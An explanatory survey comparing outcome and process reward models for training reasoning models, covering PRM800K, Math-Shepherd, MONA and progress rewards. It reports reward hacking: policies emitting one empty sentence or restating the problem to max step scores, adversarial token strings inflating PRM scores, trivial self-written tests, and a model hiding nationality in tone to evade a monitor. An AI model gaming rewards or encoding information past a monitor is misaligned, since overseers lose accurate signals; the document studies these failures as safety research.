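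The most outcome-based model generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer. The most process-based one trained on human solutions. Other models trained against either an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM). The PRM had learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators marked the first major mistake. Training against the PRM meant building each solution one step at a time, generating 96 candidates for the next step and keeping the one with the highest score. The model then trained on the finished solutions.

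At test time, every model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
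| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on right answers alone gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, and needed only one to four tokens of labelling per question instead of hundreds. But the model trained this way made more mistakes in its reasoning. The trace error rates are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. For the first row, the rate is 7.9% counting only mistakes that both raters marked, and 31.7% counting those that either marked.

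The ORM's scores agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because a model can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

Training on PRM scores did not cause decoupling here. When the model wrote a single solution, its final-answer error fell from 41.1% to 34.4%. However, the training lasted only five rounds, and the researchers used the outcome to decide when to stop, keeping the round with the lowest final-answer error.

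### Right answers by unsound reasoning

One GSM8K problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on right answers worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12. Under a final-answer reward, this solution earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

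*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such false positives into six types. The most serious is the "miracle step", where a solution reaches the right answer without deriving it. The researchers probed models for the answer directly and linked these steps to answers the models seemed to recall. This is only a correlation, and an easy problem or a guessable answer could produce the same pattern. Their remedy is to reward solutions using a rubric for each problem, but they can't fully separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of the stronger model that wrote them.

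The problem is more common on harder questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) audited leading models' solutions to mathematics and science problems. It calls a correct solution "hacked" if it replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search. The rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines.

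Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from hacked solutions. Excluding these solutions can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.5 beat Kimi-K3 on final answers, 48.1% to 46.9%, but Kimi-K3 led 41.7% to 38.0% after the exclusion.

These rates come from an automatic judge that agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and caught only 61% of the hacks they found. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the rates as lower bounds. But their definition of a hack also covers some sound reasoning. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, searched nearby and found six primes with the right product. The audit counts this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking the product proves the answer is correct.

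Telling a model not to use shortcuts reduced its accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacking also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so the instruction prevented some good solutions too. The audit shows how many shortcuts an outcome reward would reinforce, but not whether outcome rewards cause them, because it did not compare training methods.

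### PRM800K and the pressure of selection

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested process supervision with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers marked steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used it to fine-tune GPT-4 into a process reward model (PRM), which scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct.

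They then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the PRM to pick one, a method called *best-of-N selection*. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 problems, well ahead of an ORM, which did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of data, even when the large PRM also provided the outcome labels. Those labels should have excluded most solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but process supervision still had the advantage of showing where the first mistake occurred. Lightman and colleagues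 think Uesato's team found little difference in final-answer accuracy because it had too few step labels.

Lightman and colleagues never used the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing among finished answers exposes a grader's errors much less than training does. Suppose that once in a million attempts, the model writes a flawed solution that the PRM scores as correct. The chance that it appears among 1,860 samples is below 0.2%, so best-of-N can't select it more often than that. If training rewards the flawed solution, the model writes it more often, which creates more chances to reward it. After its frequency doubles about twenty times, it becomes the model's usual solution.

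This explains how a PRM can be excellent for selecting solutions but poor as a training signal. In the best-of-N experiment, the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased, with no sign that it was choosing solutions that were convincing but wrong. The decoupling that Tiwari and colleagues found came from training on PRM scores.

### DeepSeek's verdict and the return of PRMs

DeepSeek decided against process reward models (PRMs) for its reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that the first version learned only from rules that checked the answer, the code or the format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because of reward hacking. The full model used neural preference rewards only in its last stage of training, after it had learned to reason.

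DeepSeek listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful early attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it requires a separate pipeline. This is a practical judgement from one project, not a controlled comparison, and ScalePRM's success with whole-solution verdicts suggests that "inevitably" is too strong.

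Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) addressed the cost of labels in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a solution, reason about it, label each step and predict whether the whole solution was correct. The reward depended only on that last prediction, but the model also became much better at finding the first wrong step. Its score on ProcessBench, which tests this skill, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 and o1-mini scored 87.9, both without this training.

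The method works because checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues say it works less well if the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, never learns to predict the outcome well, or is too weak to reason about the steps. It also works less well if the steps are only weakly related to whether the task succeeded. On agent tasks the gain was smaller, with accuracy at finding the first error rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. These tests all used fixed solutions, so they do not show whether the checker would stay accurate if a policy were being trained to score well with it.

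### The argument that process supervision is safer

Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought helped make the safety argument known with their 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the argument with an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

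Process supervision requires graders who can judge individual steps. In school mathematics they often can, though with some difficulty. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues hired only labellers who matched the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time, and gave them the right answers. Steps are harder to judge in other fields. The area and power consumption of a finished computer chip are easy to measure, but judging each decision in its layout takes detailed expertise.

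In the first phase of Lightman's project, approved steps often failed to lead to a solution. Labellers built solutions one step at a time, continuing from a step they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in a series of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very little progress. A PRM that scores only whether the work so far is correct has the same weakness, because restating the problem is always correct. If a policy learned to keep restating the problem, its step rewards would be decoupled from the outcome, but it would be useless rather than dangerous.

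The hardest condition to meet is that the policy gains nothing from consequences the grader did not foresee, and grading every step does not guarantee this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces early steps that make a later grader easier to fool. Crediting each step only with its own grade protects against this.

Neither of the mathematics studies tests this condition. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer", but they did not train a policy on their PRM. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode in their PRM training, but a model solving grade-school word problems has nothing to tamper with. They also point out that good reasoning and good outcomes are more closely linked in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step rarely helps to solve an equation, but in other settings a model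 can raise a user's reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

Richard Ngo raised a more general objection in 2020, in *Arguments against myopic training*. A model that never receives credit for later results may still learn to plan for them, because training can produce a planner inside the model. Removing the reward for a long-term scheme removes one reason to learn it, but does not prove that the model has no such scheme. Graders also see only the written steps, which may differ from the computation behind them.

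### MONA withholds credit for later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the condition about unforeseen consequences into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action to maximise its expected return. With MONA, it maximises only

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward for the action at step i and aᵢ is an overseer's approval of it. The overseer predicts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

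Approval in MONA works like a shaping reward, but it serves a different purpose from potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy. MONA is meant to change which policy is best by removing the later rewards that make an exploit worthwhile.

The simplest of the three experiments uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box, pushes the other into the hole and then pushes in the blocking box too, earning the reward twice. When approval was based on a policy that did the task properly, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

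The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests and poor code. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.)

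In the last task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the new text. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's decisions became much less accurate, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

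The penalty may not have caused the model to hide nationality. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, the model still used the hidden code. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

MONA limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. In the grid experiment, adding noise to the approval meant that the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task. Looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick, but at intermediate distances the agent still solved the task without it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider hacking easier to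 detect and correct. MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test results.

The protection disappears if approval depends on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish each attempt and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Many automatic PRMs get their labels in a similar way, by completing a solution from each step and counting how often the answer is right. These PRMs score each step, but they don't meet the condition that makes process supervision safer.

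### How much a learner loses by seeing only outcomes

MONA gives up information about outcomes for safety. Theorists have studied the opposite case, in which a learner sees only the total reward and not the reward for each step, to find out how many more attempts it needs.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the difference can be modest when a learner works from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, and then trains on those estimates. For any policy, the error in its estimated return is at most on the order of

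H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded attempts did. If C is small, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision only by a factor that is polynomial in H.

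The size of C depends on what counts as a state. Suppose each of the expense agent's forty steps is a choice between two buttons, and the agent chose at random in the recorded attempts. If the state is the current page, a policy that always presses the correct button has a C of 2. If the state includes every earlier choice, C is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, because a random agent almost never makes all forty choices correctly. A language model's state is normally all the text so far, so C can be so large that the guarantee holds but is of little use.

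The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards add up to the outcome. A PRM's scores don't have to, so a trainer can't use the theorem to tell whether a particular PRM will cause decoupling.

Results are similar for learning by trial and error. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that outcome rewards are almost as efficient as step rewards when a related measure of coverage is small. But they also constructed two-step tasks where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d, if the learner sees only outcomes, and roughly as d² if it sees step rewards. The gap arises because the reward function has a special structure that the learner can exploit when it sees the reward for each step, but not when it sees only the total.

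Emadi (2026) proved in *The Critical Horizon* that, in long chains of reasoning, information about an early step can fade exponentially before it reaches the outcome. If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step, a learner needs on the order of (1/η)^k outcomes to judge a step k steps before the end. In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end when η is 0.9, but only about 32 when η is 0.7. Repeated attempts from the same point help less than the same number of independent attempts would, because their results are correlated.

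The expense agent shows why the signal fades. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, a correct first step raises its chance of completing the claim from zero to only 0.9³⁹, or about 1.6%, so almost every attempt fails whether or not the first step is correct. At 99% accuracy per step, a correct first step raises the chance to about 68%, so outcomes become far more informative as the agent improves. Emadi's result is consistent with that of Jia and colleagues, because coverage in this setting worsens exponentially as the chain gets longer.

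Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives a smaller gap for a different task, learning to check solutions rather than write them. For chains of n steps, outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The gap exists only if different ways of reasoning can lead to the same answers. It is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, whose polynomial limit allows a gap of this size. Guo measured a ratio of about 4.8 on MATH. The ratio is more useful than the bounds behind it, which Guo acknowledges are too loose to predict how many examples a modern model would need.

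Jia and colleagues also showed how to derive step rewards from outcomes. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return under a reference policy after the action, minus the expected return before it. They proved that the advantages of any reference policy can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Advantages work because their intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping. In a written solution with no discounting, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the expected success rate at the start, which is the same for every attempt at that problem.

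Step rewards based on Q-values don't cancel out, so an agent can collect them without improving its chance of success. If the expense agent has a 90% chance of success and takes ten actions that leave that chance unchanged, it earns a total of 9 when rewarded by Q-values and 0 when rewarded by advantages. Advantages therefore keep the policy aimed at the outcome. However, trainers usually estimate them by completing attempts and checking the results, and this kind of approval brought hacking back in the loan experiment.

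## What a step score measures

Two process reward models (PRMs) can correctly give the same step very different scores because they may estimate different things. Some estimate whether the step is correct. Others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, or the step's progress, meaning how much it changed that chance. A true statement that doesn't help solve the problem gets the top score for correctness but zero for progress. What the PRM estimates therefore affects whether a policy can earn reward by writing such statements.

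### Correctness, success chance and progress

Write x for the problem and s₁, …, sₜ for the steps written so far. *Correctness* is

Cₜ = 1 if steps s₁ to sₜ contain no error, and 0 otherwise.

A PRM of this kind estimates the probability that Cₜ is 1. The definition of Cₜ covers all the steps so far because, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains, steps after an error inherit it and can't clearly be judged correct or incorrect on their own.

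The *success chance* is

Qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | x, s₁, …, sₜ).

This number depends on who finishes the solution, since a strong solver can succeed from a position where a weak one fails. *Progress* is the change in the success chance:

Aₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁.

This is the advantage of the step, measured under whichever policy finishes the solution.

Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, where the answer is 11, and that the policy that finishes its solutions succeeds 60% of the time before any steps are written. One failed attempt might score as follows, with success chances chosen for illustration.

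| Step | Correctness | Success chance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need to find the value of x." | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Expanding the bracket gives 3x − 6 = 2x + 5." | 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| "Subtracting 2x gives x − 6 = 5." | 1 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| "So x = −1." | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

The opening sentence is true but useless. If a trainer adds up the scores, writing that sentence ten times earns 10 for correctness, 6 for chance of success and 0 for progress.

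Correctness and the chance of success can also diverge on steps that matter. Squaring both sides of the equation is a correct step, but it makes success less likely because it adds a second solution, x = 1/5, which a careless solver might report. Expanding the bracket to 3x − 2 is wrong, but a solver that checks its work may notice the error and still reach 11.

### What counts as a correct step

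Graders define correctness differently, even though it sounds like the most objective of the three. The labellers who worked for Lightman and colleagues marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive only if it also moved towards the solution. The researchers then counted neutral steps as positive, which discarded the information about progress. This hardly affected the choice among finished solutions. The PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative. It could matter much more in training, where a step like "We need to find the value of x" would earn full reward.

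*VersaPRM* (2025) labels steps "OK" if they are correct but redundant, such as those that restate earlier information. Its top label, "GOOD", also requires that a reader can easily verify the step, so a correct step that takes a long calculation to check is labeled "BAD".

*LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating each one into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In one example, a step used a true fact about xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean translation named the relevant theorem in a form the software did not accept, so *LeanPRM* labeled the step as misapplying a theorem.

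### Labels from people and from rollouts

Human marks are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with *rollouts*, which are attempts to finish a solution from a given step. A language model called the completer continues from the step N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If k of the N answers are right, the step gets one of two labels:

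soft label = k/N

hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label directly estimates the chance of success. The hard label records only whether the completer reached the answer at least once, though it can be mistaken for a mark of correctness.

The researchers checked the labels by marking 160 steps from GSM8K, the grade-school problem set, by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with 86% of the human marks. Using more rollouts reduced the agreement because it produced more false positives. If a completer recovers from a particular wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% with four rollouts and 57% with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks with more rollouts, but PRMs trained on either kind of label worked about equally well.

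The researchers used this PRM to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PRM's score served as the reward after each step. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, the set of competition problems. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

The PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting after the policy was trained. Before training, choosing among 256 solutions with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the PRM gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

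Rollouts use a lot of computing power, since every step needs its own set. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of rollouts with a binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a solution, then looks for the first error in the second half if any rollout succeeds, or in the first half if none does. A 32-step solution then needs about 5 sets of rollouts instead of 32. The search assumes that the completer can't recover from an error, so a completer that corrects itself can send the search to the wrong half.

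Trainers can also ask a language model to judge each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human marks, rollouts and language-model judges as the common sources of step labels. A method called PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels, without using step labels, and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey that describes PRIME, still calls reliable step labels the central challenge for PRMs.

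### Why rollout labels don't measure correctness

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared the sources directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chooses one of eight solutions, and only the chosen solution's final answer counts.

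| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. (A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, better than any of the three PRMs.) Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts estimate what might happen after a step, but the step's correctness doesn't depend on what follows. A completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step or fail from a correct one.

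Both errors appear in the results. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard problems, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41.3% of fully correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human marks. We would expect this if the completer often failed from correct steps. On GSM8K, where completers rarely fail, the rollout PRM did better than the one trained on human marks. Zhang and colleagues tested for the opposite error using solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in only 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human marks.

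ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, so it is a poor test of how well a PRM estimates the chance of success. The low scores show that rollout labels measure something other than correctness, but they don't show that the labels are poor estimates of the chance of success. The comparison with human marks is also imperfect, because PRM800K contains different solutions from the ones with rollout labels. The judge and rollout labels cover the same 860,000 solutions, so the gap between them is better evidence.

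Rollout labels also depend on which model completes the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that completers that reflect on and correct their work make wrong steps look good. A stronger completer can therefore produce less accurate labels of step correctness.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and a judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the method to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) instead trains one model on separate labels for correctness and for the chance of success.

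### Reward Under Attack

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues tested one PRM of each kind. The Qwen PRM estimates correctness, and a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, and a solution gets the score of its last step. Skywork comes in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers first had GPT-4o, a language model, edit solutions from ProcessBench, and they measured how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed. Four kinds of edit changed only the style, by rephrasing a solution, adding words, removing words or reordering a step. Another four changed the logic or the question.

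| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Style only (four kinds) | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style rightly had no effect on either PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues criticise both PRMs for missing many of the logical errors, but how far a score should fall after an error depends on what the PRM estimates. In their example of a false assumption, the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 suddenly appears in the solution, which then continues as before. A score for correctness should fall sharply, while a score for the chance of success should hardly change if the final answer is still right, so the small change in Skywork's score may not be a mistake. Changing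 the numbers in the question is a better test for Skywork, because the old answer is then usually wrong. Its score fell by only 0.45 on average, although scores that started low could not fall far.

The results for the unrelated question are unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's barely changed, but the summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen.

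Next, the researchers used the PRMs' gradients to search for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised each string on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition and tested it on eight from 2025. With a string of 100 tokens, the small Skywork PRM's average score on the 2025 solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose much less, from 0.320 to 0.377. The strings that worked consisted mostly of connecting words and formatting.

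The search failed against the Qwen PRM, and the average score of the 2025 solutions fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the worst-step rule, because raising one step's score tended to lower another's. But the search also failed to return the 2024 solutions to the score they had before it added anything, so the search may have been weak.

Ordinary training then revealed an exploit in the Qwen PRM that the search had not. When the researchers used GRPO to train their 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems with this PRM's scores, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for a correctness score to penalise.

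With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers had this policy's solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

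Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because the PRM may also have been overrating the mathematical content.

A PRM can ignore style in ordinary text and still reward it during GRPO training, because the editing test measured the effect of typical rewordings, whereas GRPO keeps whatever scores best, including wordings that ordinary solutions almost never contain. The PRM's size may also have contributed. The editing test used the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork, while the training run used the smaller one, which the token search had fooled far more easily.

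The policy also had very little accuracy to lose. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3–4% accuracy is about one problem. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same training would damage a policy that could already solve many of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a PRM trained on ground-truth labels was prone to rapid reward hacking in reinforcement learning. But Mistral-7B improved when trained with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, on problems easier than AIME's.

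A solution's score also depends on how the trainer combines its step scores. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) found that confident padding often raised the Qwen PRM's score for a wrong solution when that score was the average of the step scores, but almost never when it was the lowest step score.

### Paying for progress

A progress score would have been zero for the policy's empty sentence, because that sentence brings the problem no closer to a solution. For this reason, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should measure progress. They also point out that a policy may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer, which a correctness score would discourage.

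The researchers first trained a policy without progress scores, rewarding it for the success chance at each step. It learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The success chance came from a strong solver, which could often finish the problem with or without the restatement, so the restatement earned a high score. Better answers would have earned more, but the policy never returned to them, and the same thing happened in several training runs. The paper prints four of the answers, one of which is correct.

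This failure is closer to stalled learning than to a reward that ranks the wrong policy first. Setlur and colleagues note that success chance and progress would give the same update if the algorithm could compare every possible next step from the same point, because they differ only by Qₜ₋₁, which is the same for all those steps. In practice, the algorithm samples only a few steps, and subtracting Qₜ₋₁ removes a large source of noise.

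Their method combines the outcome with progress. The policy π earns an effective reward for step t of

Qₜ(π) + α × Aₜ(μ),

where Qₜ(π) is the policy's own chance of success, which the outcome reward supplies, and α is a weight. Aₜ(μ) is the progress that the step makes for another policy, μ, called the *prover*. To measure it, the researchers let the prover finish solutions from different steps and train a model on the results.

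The prover has to differ from the policy because a standard algorithm already computes the policy's own advantages from the outcome reward. Adding them again produces the same update as outcome reward alone.

The prover's strength matters too. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so in both cases progress is close to zero everywhere. One way to adjust the strength is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right, so that the prover's success chance is

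Q(μ) = 1 − (1 − Q(π))ᴷ.

If the policy's chance of success is 0.15 after a good step and 0.05 after a bad one, the gap is 0.10. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.48 and 0.19, a gap of 0.29. With K = 100, they are nearly 1 and 0.99, so the gap almost disappears. In the experiments, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32 when the scores guided a search for solutions.

Setlur and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy, assuming exact values. The bound is proportional to

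Var[A(μ)] + E[A(μ) × A(π)],

where the variance and the average are over the steps the policy might take next. The variance is large when the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other term is negative when the prover and the policy tend to disagree about which steps help. Neither term requires the prover to be the better solver, so a weak prover can improve a stronger policy.

The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH problems. In reinforcement learning, adding progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over an outcome reward model and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier automated PRMs had gained 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both the 2- and the 9-billion-parameter policies. The policies overtook their provers after a few updates, but the gains continued with the progress model unchanged. Using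 the scores to guide a search, without further training, improved accuracy by more than 8% over choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model.

Progress is also a difference in potential, with Qₜ(μ) as the potential function and no discounting. When exact progress scores are summed over a solution, the intermediate potentials cancel, as in the shaping theorem and in Jia and colleagues' result on advantages. A policy can therefore raise the total only by improving the outcome.

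Setlur and colleagues' update does not fully have this protection, because it credits each step only with its own progress, not with later gains or losses. Suppose a clever substitution raises the prover's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 but lowers the policy's from 0.4 to 0.2, because the policy can't finish the argument. With α = 1, the substitution scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A step that changes neither chance scores 0.4, so the update favours the step that makes the policy less likely to succeed. The second term in the bound measures this kind of disagreement.

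### Errors in a progress score

A trainer never has the exact success chance. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats it as a hidden quantity that a PRM has to learn from a limited number of rollouts. With eight rollouts and a true chance of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard deviation is about 0.25. That is larger than the 0.20 progress score for expanding the bracket in the algebra example, so a useless step can easily look like a useful one.

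*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels each step by comparing rollout scores before and after it. The researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand and corrected 46. They warn that a loose threshold for progress produces more false positives.

Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a trained model also makes systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. Suppose the model's estimate after step t is Qₜ + eₜ, where eₜ is its error. The progress score for the step is then

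Aₜ + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁),

and over a solution of T steps the errors add up to e_T − e₀. The error at the start, e₀, is the same for every attempt at the problem, so the policy can't change it. But the policy can earn more by ending its solutions in text that the model overrates.

Progress scores would not have fixed the Skywork run. Skywork scored each solution by its estimate after the last step. Subtracting the estimate at the start would have lowered the scores before and after training by the same amount, so the gain would still have been 0.395. If the estimate correctly stays the same after an empty sentence, a policy trained on progress scores no longer benefits from writing one and stopping, but it still benefits from a convincing wrong answer.

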